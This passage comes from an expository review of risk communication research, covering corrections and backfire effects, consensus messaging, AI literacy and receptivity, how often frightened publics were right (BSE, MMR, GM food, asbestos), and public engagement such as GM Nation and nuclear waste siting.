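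For about a decade, critics of the deficit model could point to an experiment that seemed to settle the second claim. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave students a mock news story in which President Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added that inspectors had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read this correction believed more strongly that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who did not read it. People called this the backfire effect, and many took it as a reason not to argue with false beliefs at all.

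Other researchers then struggled to replicate the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections with more than 10,000 people on 52 political issues, choosing ones on which the parties were bitterly divided. None backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that backfire seems to be rare. In his view, false beliefs last because the benefit of a correction fades and because politicians and the media keep repeating the claim.

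So the argument that correction makes things worse no longer has much support. But changing a belief doesn't necessarily change what someone wants. Nyhan and Reifler joined Wood and Porter to test corrections of claims Donald Trump had made about crime and unemployment during the 2016 campaign. His supporters accepted the corrections to a fair degree but liked him as much as before.

In 2014 Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues published a trial with 1,759 American parents, some of whom read official information that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism. Fewer of them believed in the link afterwards. But among the parents who had disliked vaccines most, those who read the correction said they were less likely to vaccinate a future child, perhaps because it made them think of their other objections. The harm appeared only in this subgroup and in answers about a hypothetical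 child, so it doesn't justify withholding the information. The trial does show that a health department could correct the belief without increasing vaccinations.

### Telling people what the experts agree on

Explaining the science of a risk takes time, and few people want to learn it. It is quicker to tell them how many experts agree. Supporters of this method call their theory the gateway belief model. People typically underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so the communicator first corrects that estimate. Under this model, people who come to think that nearly all experts accept a claim should become more inclined to accept it themselves, then more worried, and finally more willing to support action.

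This is still the deficit model, except that the fact people are given is that experts agree. It also conflicts with Kahan's account, under which people would dismiss a consensus they dislike and end up further apart in their views.

The largest international test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), involved 10,527 people. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Others also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read about something unrelated. The first message raised people's estimates of the consensus by nearly half a standard deviation, which is large for a single sentence, but raised their belief in climate change and their worry about it by a tenth of a standard deviation or less. It had no direct effect on their support for public action, and adding the statement about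 a crisis had no further effect.

The large change in the estimate is unsurprising, since people had just read the answer. The drop after that is more informative. The same message would look very successful if judged by whether the public knows the 97% figure, but it would look like a failure if judged by support for a carbon tax. Supporters of the model reply that the message raises support indirectly, through belief and worry. They may be right, but the experimenters randomly assigned only the message, so they could not be sure that the belief caused the support.

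The results fit Kahan's prediction less well. The messages had larger effects on right-leaning people and on those who distrusted climate scientists, probably because these groups had underestimated the consensus most. People who reject the experts' conclusion can apparently still learn what the experts think and move slightly towards it. The participants were online volunteers, not representative samples of their countries, and they answered immediately after seeing the messages.

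Nearly all of this research concerns risks that scientists want people to take more seriously. An official who wants to calm people about GM food or a waste site has the opposite task, and a method that slightly raises worry may not lower it equally well. Consensus messages also require scientists to agree, which limits their use for new technologies.

### Knowing more about AI and wanting it less

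With artificial intelligence, even the direction of the correlation is in doubt. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI tended to be more open to it, though most people they asked expected the opposite. The pattern appeared across countries in international polling. It also usually held among individuals in six further studies, which tested people on how AI works and asked about their use of it or their interest in using it. For instance, American students who understood AI less were more likely to use it for their assignments.

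Tully and her colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program works may feel awe when it writes a poem, while someone who knows about training data and statistical prediction sees a clever technique. When they varied the task, the link was strong for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as humour or emotional support, and weakened or vanished for tasks like analysing data, which people don't expect to seem magical.

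This result seems bad for anyone who hopes to win acceptance for AI by explaining it, and the researchers suggested that companies might lose customers by demystifying their products. But in the same studies, people who knew less about AI also tended to think it less capable and less ethical, and to fear its effect on humanity more, even though they wanted to use it. A survey would therefore have had to measure both enthusiasm and fear to detect their fear and correctly judge what they were going to do.

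The evidence on individuals is better than the comparison between countries, which differ in wealth and many other ways besides what people know about AI. But Tully and her colleagues measured people's AI literacy and did not try to change it, so their work leaves the same uncertainty about causes as Allum's and Kahan's. They also tested technical understanding, and a person can know how a language model is trained without ever having heard an argument about losing control of one. Hearing that argument might have a quite different effect from learning about training.

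### Why practitioners still believe it

Simis and colleagues suggested four reasons why the deficit model persists. Scientific training encourages scientists to think that evidence settles disputes, and they expect the public to reason the same way. Few graduate programmes in science teach communication. Scientists with a low opinion of the social sciences were more likely to accept the model, and they are presumably the least likely to read research that criticises it. Finally, the model suits policy because a ministry can easily fund an education campaign.

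Dozens of American companies hope to generate power by fusing atoms, as the sun does. None has yet produced more energy than its machine consumes, and the industry does not yet have a hostile public. For *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy*, Owens, Daly and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in the industry, from 14 organisations, including engineers, executives and public relations staff. One said that "the most important thing in my mind is to mitigate fear", and thought the way to do it was to communicate what the industry knows and what it would like to find out.

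Most of the interviewees worried that people confuse fusion with fission, the process used in existing nuclear power stations. They have some reason to worry, because earlier research found that people's attitudes to fission were the best single predictor of their support for fusion, and the two technologies differ in their waste and safety. Filling this gap in knowledge might help, but some companies have instead stopped saying "nuclear". One interviewee found this hard to defend technically but did it because his employer told him to. A company that believed in the deficit model would explain the word, because dropping it gives the public less information.

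The interviews also suggest why speakers don't find out that a talk has failed. Most of the experience they described came from classrooms, science fairs and laboratory tours, where the audience is young or has chosen to come. "You see smiling faces", one said. Another recalled that the communications staff had praised an event he spoke at, but added, "I have no idea what the audience thinks." Owens's team also cites a 2013 study of scientists, which found that believing public ignorance does harm was among the strongest predictors of taking part in outreach. The scientists who meet the public are therefore more likely than others to hold the deficit model, and friendly audiences give them little reason to drop it.

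The interviewees were volunteers, many of them recruited through the industry's network. Owens and colleagues also had to decide which remarks belonged to which model of communication, and some of their decisions look debatable. They count honesty and transparency partly as signs of deficit thinking, although an advocate of dialogue would want both. Several interviewees also stressed listening. One had sat at a round table with local people whose worries were not the ones the company had expected. Another more or less changed his field of research after he could not tell a visitor on a tour why a machine looked the way it did.

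### How much of the model is left

The deficit model's claims about belief hold up better than their reputation suggests. A clear correction usually makes people's beliefs more accurate, at least for a while, even among those who would prefer it to be false. People who know more science also view it a little more favourably almost everywhere. Practitioners who think facts work have seen them work, which is probably another reason the model persists.

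Giving people information has done poorly at getting them to accept a risk. A fact that changes what people believe often changes their worry less, and what they want done little or not at all. More knowledge can go with less enthusiasm, as with AI, or with wider disagreement, as with climate change. Even in Sandman's "sweet spot", facts are most likely to change the minds of people who have not taken a side and who object to the technology because of a specific factual mistake.

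An official can find out whether the audience is like that before printing anything, by asking opponents of a waste site what they would want if the official estimate of the risk were correct. Those who would drop their objection need better evidence for the estimate, and the official should give it to them. A clearer leaflet about the estimate won't satisfy the rest, because they object for other reasons.

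## How often have frightened publics been right?

It makes sense to ask opponents of a waste site to suppose that the official estimate is correct only if it is correct. Official estimates have sometimes been badly wrong, and the people who were frightened were right. Other people have been frightened of things that never hurt anyone. An official facing a new alarm would like to know how often each has happened.

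### What an alarm is worth

Public fear and anger are evidence of danger only if they are more common when the danger is real. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common they are. It is the probability that a seriously harmful technology alarms the public, divided by the probability that a harmless one does.

In an invented example, 5% of new technologies are seriously harmful, and the public is alarmed by 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 4. Out of 1,000 technologies, 50 are harmful, and 40 of those cause alarm. Of the other 950, 190 cause alarm. So 40 of the 230 alarming technologies are harmful, or about 17%, compared with 5% of all new technologies. Of the 770 that don't cause alarm, 10 are harmful, or 1.3%.

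If alarm is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 5%, no matter how many risks the public fears.

Even with a ratio of 4, about 83% of the alarms are false. Whether to investigate them depends on the stakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the harm would cost £1 billion, and that an investigation costs £50 million and has an even chance of preventing it. For a technology picked at random, the investigation would save £25 million on average, half its cost. For one that has alarmed the public, it would save £87 million on average, so the alarm is a good enough reason to investigate even though it is probably false. If the harm would cost £100 billion, investigating would pay even for technologies that worry nobody, so it would be foolish to wait for an alarm. The case for investigating is stronger still if the harm is irreversible, because a government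 can't wait for clear evidence and then repair the damage.

The example sorts technologies into harmful and harmless, but real problems rarely divide so clearly, as the US National Academies pointed out about chemicals that may cause cancer. It also leaves out where the alarm came from. If people are frightened because scientists have published a warning, a regulator who has read the warning learns little more from the fear.

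### Two collections of cases

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, is a well-known collection of warnings that proved right. It traces the history of fourteen hazards, including asbestos, benzene and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, from the first credible warning to what governments did about it. In all fourteen cases, governments treated something as harmless until the evidence of harm became too strong to dismiss. Many of the contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for instance, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on ozone.

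The editors chose hazards whose effects were already well understood, so the collection could not show how often warnings are right. They asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, in which a government had taken precautions against a danger that didn't exist, but judged none of the suggestions suitable. The American Council on Science and Health, a critic of regulation, published its own collection, *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), which included only scares it considered unfounded. Kuran and Sunstein relied on this review for Love Canal.

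When the European Environment Agency published a second volume in 2013, it tried to fill the gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of critics' books and reports. They checked each case against the findings of international scientific panels, or national ones if there were none, or failing that against journal articles. They accepted it as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the danger did not exist. Counting up their list gives these totals:

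| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Love Canal |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Alar |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced, because false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. The 28 real risks weaken the critics' case, since the critics had presumably picked their best examples. But the low number of false alarms depends heavily on how Hansen and Tickner defined one. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36. If the 11 unregulated alarms were also baseless, it would reach 47, more than half the list. Hansen and Tickner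 also didn't collect a comparable list of missed dangers, so they couldn't say which mistake is more common.

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Cox had already criticised an earlier version of the review, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He argued that it called many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. In one case, he said, it treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real. Hansen and Tickner accept that such judgements are partly subjective, and they published their verdicts so that others could repeat the exercise.

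Some of their verdicts are wrong in the other direction. They list BSE as uncertain, although in 2000 a British public inquiry had called its link to a fatal human disease "clearly established".

Their four false alarms are also weak evidence about frightened publics, because experts or officials started at least three of them. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. The US Department of Agriculture overestimated the threat from a maize disease. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists saw a resemblance to the 1918 flu, and the experts President Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. Forty million people had been vaccinated when reports of a rare nerve disease among them stopped the programme, and the epidemic never came. Consumers'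 reluctance played a large part only in the fourth case, food irradiation, and even there the regulator had withdrawn a permission because of adverse results in animals.

### British beef

British vets identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in 1986. Cattle caught it from feed containing the remains of other animals, and it destroyed their brains. People feared they could catch the disease by eating beef, which some schools had stopped serving by 1990. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

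Officials thought BSE would probably behave like scrapie, a similar sheep disease that was not known to infect people. In case they were wrong, the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle from human food, and it repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. Cleeland (2018), in *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom*, puts the toll at 164 people in Britain, along with 4.4 million cattle slaughtered as a precaution.

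The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) concluded that ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. It did not find that the government had lied, but it called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. According to the Inquiry, some statements that beef was safe did not mention that this depended on the precautions, so people took them to mean that BSE could not infect humans. The government also failed to explain the possible danger to those carrying out and enforcing the precautions, and their work was less rigorous because of the general belief that BSE did not threaten human life. Reassurance therefore misled people about the risk and may also have exposed them to more infected meat.

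The Inquiry, quoted in The Independent, said that officials felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen, though many of them could see objectively that it might. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, are harsher and reject policymakers' claim to have been extremely cautious. Aldy and Viscusi (2013), whose tradition is much closer to Sunstein's, also call the episode a major policy disaster in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*.

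The public was right that beef could kill them, though how right depends on what they feared. The 164 deaths amount to about 1 in 350,000 of the population, a risk that Sunstein might well have used as an example of one that people exaggerate. But nobody could have calculated that figure in 1990, before the deaths, and by Sunstein's own account people cannot neglect odds that are unknown.

### The MMR vaccine

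Two years after the announcement about beef, Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about twelve children with bowel problems, most of whom also had autism. Parents or doctors recalled that the first signs of autism had appeared within two weeks of the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Many parents feared that the vaccine caused autism. Health officials said the vaccine was safe and kept recommending it, but vaccination rates in Britain fell.

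Autism usually becomes noticeable at about the age when children receive the vaccine, so some cases will closely follow vaccination by chance. To test whether the vaccine causes autism, researchers have to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children. A 2002 Danish study of more than half a million children found no difference in autism rates between the two groups. Hansen and Tickner report that other large studies also found no link, and that the few small studies that supported one had serious flaws. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004, and *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper in 2010.

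Hansen and Tickner mistakenly name the suspected cause as thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that MMR never contained. The error doesn't affect their conclusion about autism, but it suggests how hard it is for two people to judge 88 scientific disputes.

The study does not count the MMR scare as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but for anyone asking how often the public is right, the scare is one of the clearest false alarms on record.

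### Genetically modified food

British shoppers in the late 1990s feared that GM food would make them ill and that GM crops would damage the countryside. Ministers replied that regulators had checked every approved food. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products anyway, and the government later held a national public debate about the crops.

Americans ate genetically modified (GM) foods for the next two decades, while western Europeans mostly avoided them. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and compared the health of the two populations. It found no sign that GM food had changed the rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, food allergies or the other conditions it examined. It also found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The illnesses people feared have not appeared,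 though a comparison of whole populations could miss a small effect, and the finding doesn't cover every future crop.

The fear that GM crops would harm the countryside was better founded. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds, and fewer of some insects, in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields. The reverse was true for maize. The differences came from the weedkillers that farmers could use on each crop, not from the inserted gene, so opponents were partly right about the harm but mostly wrong about how it would happen.

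### A century of asbestos

Asbestos was in schools, hospitals and homes for decades before most people worried about it. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the first British warning to Lucy Deane, a factory inspector who wrote in 1898 that the dust injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. Nobody refuted her report or acted on it. A year later a London doctor saw a patient who had worked in a factory room where asbestos fibres were combed. The patient said this was the most dangerous part of the job, and that the nine others working there when he started had all died at around thirty. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked whether the other nine had died.

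Officials eventually carried out a proper study and found that 66% of workers with at least twenty years' exposure had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Britain introduced the world's first controls on asbestos dust in 1931. Over the next 37 years it prosecuted two defendants for breaking them. Imports kept growing, even after research linked asbestos to lung cancer in the 1950s and to mesothelioma, an otherwise very rare cancer, in 1960.

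Public feeling finally had an effect in 1982, when Yorkshire Television showed a two-hour documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had mesothelioma after working for a few months in an asbestos factory. The epidemiologist Richard Doll, whose own study had established the risk of lung cancer from asbestos, was among those who criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional. The government responded by implementing recommendations an official committee had made three years earlier, and then lowered the exposure limits further. When Britain banned the last type of asbestos at the end of the 1990s, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there.

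Gee and Greenberg say much more about official inaction than about public opinion, and probably not everyone was calm. The man from the factory knew his job was dangerous but was in no position to alarm anyone else. As with radon in New Jersey, most people's lack of worry was not evidence that they were safe.

### Right about the danger, right about the institution

People who distrust an official assurance are judging the official as well as the hazard, and they can be right about one and wrong about the other. In the BSE case, the public was right about the danger and partly right about the government. The charge that the government lied did not hold up, but it had failed to tell people about a possible risk. The sheep farmers Wynne studied were also only partly right.

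If officials would say that beef was safe whether or not it was, hearing them say so should change nobody's mind. The BSE Inquiry concluded that the affair had damaged confidence in what the government said about risks in general. A parent who remembered March 1996 therefore had a fair reason, in 1998, to give little weight to an official assurance about vaccines. Her distrust was not evidence that MMR caused autism, but it meant she needed evidence from other sources, which researchers in several countries supplied within a few years. Health officials were right about MMR, and parents who accused them of hiding a danger were wrong, though BSE made their distrust understandable.

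The two judgements are easier to separate in the case of GM food. A shopper may have been wrong to expect it to make her ill but right to complain that companies had put unlabelled GM ingredients in her food without asking her, for a benefit that went mainly to farmers and seed companies. That complaint isn't evidence about whether GM food is safe, and safety tests can't resolve it.

### What a proper test would need

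Four cases can't settle how often the public is right, and neither can a hundred if they were chosen for being memorable. Deadly hazards that officials ignored and panics over nothing both make good stories. In the invented example, 760 of the 1,000 technologies were harmless and worried nobody, and no one would think to write a chapter about them. Without counting them, no one can say how often a harmless technology causes alarm, which is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

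Successful precautions also make it hard to tell whether a fear was justified. The European Environment Agency notes that the United States banned meat from scrapie-infected sheep and goats from the food chain in the early 1970s, and that this may have helped it avoid BSE. If so, the ban would have made an American who had worried about infected meat look foolish. The agency also mentions the "millennium bug" as a possible false alarm. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but programmers had spent years repairing computers, so the lack of failures alone can't show whether the danger was real.

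The nearest thing to a proper test is a book by the Syracuse University sociologist Allan Mazur. He took 31 public controversies of 1948 to 1971 from a list that Edward Lawless had published in 1977, when many were still unresolved. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in Resources, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings were right more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from a government agent or a citizens' group, and when the news wasn't already full of other scares. Neither the amount of coverage nor hype by journalists or campaigners made a warning more or less likely to be valid.

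The last finding is a reason not to use the strength of public alarm as a measure of danger, since media coverage probably follows alarm and feeds it. But Mazur's rules have important exceptions. Rachel Carson wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and citizen, just after scares over cranberries and the drug thalidomide, so both rules would have counted against her warning.

Mazur studied only warnings that became controversies, so we can't calculate the likelihood ratio for alarm from his 58% success rate either. That rate would require a ratio of about 26 if 5% of all technologies were harmful, but only about 2 if 40% were. Nobody knows the true percentage, which depends on how much harm counts as serious.

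A proper test would start with a complete list of the technologies introduced in some period, such as every new food additive of the 1970s. One group of researchers would measure how alarmed the public was at the time, without knowing what happened later. Another group would judge the harm decades afterwards, without knowing about the alarm, and allow for any harm that regulation had prevented. The researchers would also need to record what experts believed at the time, to find out whether public alarm helped predict harm beyond what expert opinion already predicted.

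No published study seems to have done all this, but some of the data already exist. About forty years ago, Slovic and his colleagues recorded how laypeople and experts rated dozens of hazards, and someone could now compare those ratings with what happened. Most of those hazards were already well known, though, so the comparison would be less useful for judging people's first reactions to something new.

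## Does public engagement deliver what its supporters claim?

People's reasons for fearing a risk may be a better guide to the danger than how alarmed they are, and officials can learn those reasons by asking. Supporters of public engagement say it also leads to better decisions, makes those decisions more legitimate, and increases public trust in the institutions that make them.

### From open meetings to mini-publics

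The simplest form of engagement is an open meeting, where anyone can turn up and speak. A government can also publish a proposal and invite comments, put members of the public on an advisory committee, or ask the affected groups to negotiate a rule among themselves. People with strong views and paid campaigners are the most likely to come to an open meeting, so officials may mistake their views for everybody's.

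A mini-public, a small group of citizens usually chosen by lot, is meant to avoid this. For example, organisers might write to 10,000 random addresses, get 400 volunteers, and draw 50 of them so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The members are usually paid a fee and meet over several weekends. They question scientists, officials and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups with a trained facilitator, then draft recommendations and vote on them. In the better versions, the government promises beforehand to respond publicly to each recommendation and give its reasons.

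Citizens' juries and the larger citizens' assemblies bring together a random sample of people to deliberate and write a joint report. A deliberative poll also uses a random sample, but instead of writing a report, the participants answer the same questionnaire before and after deliberating, and the organisers publish the change in their answers.

Choosing participants by lot reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it. In the example, 96% of the households didn't volunteer anyone, and people who give up several weekends to discuss nuclear waste may differ from their neighbours in ways that matching on age and region can't correct.

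### Acceptance without a better decision

Public engagement can achieve one of its three aims without achieving the others, as an experiment by Joseph Arvai shows. He surveyed 378 people about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator on a space mission. Everyone read the same account of the risks and benefits. Some then read that experts had planned the mission, while others read that the planners had relied equally on experts and active public participation. The second group supported the decision significantly more, although both groups ranked the generator's risks about the same. *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of a 2008 review by the US National Research Council, treats the result as evidence of legitimacy.

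The generator was identical in both versions, so the extra support did not come from a better decision. An organisation could presumably gain the same support by falsely claiming to have consulted people, at least until people found out.

### Getting the right science

Engagement can improve a decision by changing what experts study. In 1983 the National Research Council described risk characterisation as the last step of an assessment, a summary that needed no new scientific ideas. Its 1996 report *Understanding Risk* rejected this view. *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the report's opening chapter, says scientists must get the science right and also get "the right science", meaning studies of the questions on which the decision depends.

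One of its examples is a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio. Experts assessed the risks before, during and after construction, and later ran test burns to reduce the remaining uncertainty, but these only increased the controversy. Residents had asked about accidents during start-up, shut-down and transport. Analysts eventually included these, but never dealt with the worry that an incinerator would encourage industry to produce more hazardous waste. Some neighbours also had a suspicion that a more precise estimate of the emissions could not address. They suspected that by the time the test burns were over, the owners would have spent so much that the government could no longer refuse permission, whatever the tests found.

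The Council's remedy was what the National Academies call an "analytic-deliberative process", in which scientists, officials and affected people decide together what to study, discuss the assumptions and results, and return to the analysis when the discussion raises something new. California tried a version of this in 1992, when it set out to rank environmental risks. At the participants' request, the organisers created a committee on environmental justice, which objected that ranking risks by size gave too little weight to communities that faced many risks at once. The project then focused more on how risks were distributed, which pleased some people and dismayed others.

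All this takes time and money. The Council accepted that concerns about practicality were legitimate, and expected most risks to need very little deliberation. It reserved extensive deliberation for a few important decisions where people were likely to dispute the science, the fairness of the process or the goal itself.

### Two hundred and thirty-nine cases

*Understanding Risk* relied largely on examples and practical experience. Twelve years later, the Council reviewed the research and concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of environmental decisions when it is done well.

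In the largest study in the review, Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford coded 239 American cases by how intensively people took part. They rated fewer than a quarter of the public meetings and hearings as highly successful, compared with more than 90% of the negotiations and mediations. But they warned that the intensive processes sometimes reached agreement by leaving out awkward people or issues. Negotiations have room for few participants, which favours organised groups that can afford to send someone.

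Another study compared eight rules that the Environmental Protection Agency had negotiated with interested parties and six that it had written in the usual way. The 152 participants preferred the negotiated rules on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis, but those rules ended up in court just as often. Similarly, people involved in 20 American estuaries with a participatory planning programme thought their policies fairer and more effective than did people in 10 estuaries without one, but they did worse on a measure of whether participants actually cooperated. The programme may have attracted the more difficult estuaries, or it may have changed what people said more than what they did.

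Most of this evidence is participants' opinions, and someone who enjoyed the meetings may also think better of the science. The National Academies acknowledge this halo effect, and add that researchers who favour participation are more likely to study it. They still think the results agree too well across different methods and settings to be explained by bias. That is reasonable for satisfaction and perceived fairness, but the evidence that engagement improves decisions is weaker, because few of the studies measured the quality of decisions by anything other than opinion.

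Beierle and Cayford found no sign of the trade-off that critics such as Breyer would expect, in which officials gain public support by adopting worse policy. Their five measures of success, including decision quality and trust in institutions, all tended to rise and fall together, with a median correlation of 0.46. The halo effect could also explain part of this, but a severe trade-off would probably have shown up anyway.

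Deliberative polls give better evidence about opinions because some have had control groups. Participants learned facts about the issue, and those who learned most changed their minds most. This is more than leaflets usually achieve. But the groups were as likely to move apart as to move together, so officials cannot rely on a deliberative poll to win people over.

The full review, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), edited by Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern, lists conditions for success that mostly concern the organisers. An agency should know why it is consulting people, commit itself to using the results, start early enough for them to matter, and provide enough money and staff. Meeting time also seems to matter. At the government's nuclear weapons clean-up sites, the two advisory boards that met for two days every other month scored highly on every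 measure. Four boards with the same committees that met for three or four hours a month did only slightly better than average, though boards that are going well may also choose to meet for longer. Participation has sometimes "done more harm than good" where agencies ignore such conditions, according to a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*.

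### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government asked the public whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Three years earlier, the House of Lords committee had called for dialogue, and an advisory commission had recommended a national debate. The government first offered £250,000 for the debate. Hagan reports in *UK extends GM crops debate deadline* that the government doubled the sum and allowed more time after eleven of the advisers helping to set up the debate attacked the government's commitment.

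The organisers began with nine small workshops, eight of them for people who had not been involved in the issue, and used what they heard to write the questions. Over six weeks that summer they held six large public meetings and about 40 regional ones, while local groups ran more than 600 of their own. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) gives an estimate of 20,000 attendees at these meetings. Anyone could also fill in a feedback form, and more than 36,500 people did.

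The forms were overwhelmingly hostile. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), a campaign site's copy of part of the official findings, shows that 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and only 8% were happy to eat GM food. The official evaluators, Rowe's team, then commissioned a survey of 1,363 people chosen to represent the whole population. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% of them opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The two groups also differed on some of the arguments:

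| Agreed that | Feedback forms | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| We don't know enough about long-term health effects | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers, for example with cheaper food | 14% | 45% |

So most of the public shared the activists' doubts about safety but also saw possible benefits, which the activists generally rejected. *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) describes British opinion as fragmented, with a lot of ambivalence alongside outright opposition.

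CropGen, a lobby group funded by the biotechnology industry, complained that obviously one-sided opponents had set up and chaired many of the meetings. The organisers checked a sample of 200 forms for signs of a coordinated campaign and found only three with the same copied text. Even without coordination, people who disliked GM food were more likely to take part.

The organisers had foreseen this and recruited 77 people who were not strongly involved in the subject into ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings the members kept diaries and read official material and whatever else they could find. They were more open-minded than the people at the public meetings and more willing to accept that GM crops might eventually bring benefits, but the more they learned, the more they worried about the risks.

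Friends of the Earth took this as proof that informed people reject GM crops, though Sunstein might have concluded that talking about a small risk frightens people. The result can't settle the matter, because it came from only 77 people, with no matched group who ignored the subject for the same fortnight. There is little sign that the debate alarmed the country as a whole. In polls compared by Ipsos, opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% after the debate, while the share with no preference grew. The last poll was designed differently, so the fall may not be real, but the polls don't suggest a rise.

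In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape that had harmed wildlife in the field trials, and would accept, under certain conditions, the GM maize that had not (Hansard, 2004). The trials alone would have suggested the same decision. An opposition MP said the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed GM crops, and asked what the point of it had been. Beckett replied that it was never meant to be a referendum. She was right, and the 90% figure described only the people who had filled in forms, but the government had promised to listen and could point to little that the debate had changed. Another minister, Elliot Morley, insisted two months later that the public response had "shaped our response", but Rowe and colleagues found no clear input from the debate.

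Bayer gave up the maize within weeks. The company said the government's constraints had made it uneconomic, according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004). Opponents of GM crops got what they wanted, though the debate probably had little to do with it.

Participants enjoyed the large meetings and thought they were fairly run, but many suspected that their views would make little difference. In *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), a committee of MPs called the exercise "an opportunity missed" and blamed the government for setting too small a budget and too tight a deadline. The economic study, the scientific review and the field trial results appeared too late to inform the discussion. The debate fell short of the Council's later standards for funding, timing and commitment to using its results, so it is better evidence about badly prepared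 consultation than about engagement in general.

### Nuclear waste and the right to refuse

Some governments have done more than listen to local people, most clearly in the search for places to bury nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

In 1987 the US Congress chose Nevada's Yucca Mountain as the only site to study for burying nuclear waste, over the state's objections. The government spent billions of dollars studying possible leaks. By 1996, according to the National Academies, many technical experts thought the site potentially acceptable, but most Nevadans did not. The studies had not addressed the Nevadans' main objections. Their state had no nuclear power stations and had already hosted the country's nuclear weapons tests, so they thought it unfair to send them everyone else's waste. Nobody had made a convincing case that the waste had to go underground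 soon either, since regulators considered surface storage safe for decades.

In *Earning Public Trust and Confidence*, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB) recommended that the US Department of Energy involve affected states, communities and tribes early and continuously, and use at least some of their suggestions. Nevada formally vetoed the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in 2002, but Congress overrode the veto. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, before any waste had arrived.

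In Finland, parliament can't override a host municipality's veto. Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted in 2000 to accept a nuclear waste repository. The company in charge has since built it and rehearsed burial with non-radioactive canisters in 2024, but was still waiting for its operating licence in 2025. The Swedish waste company left two northern towns, Storuman and Malå, after residents voted against its plans in the 1990s. It later chose Forsmark, next to an existing nuclear power station, and the municipality agreed in 2020. Construction began in January 2025. Canada invited communities to volunteer in 2010, and 22 came forward. In 2024 it selected a site in north-western Ontario after the nearby township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation consented. The repository still needs regulatory approval and is unlikely to open before the 2040s.

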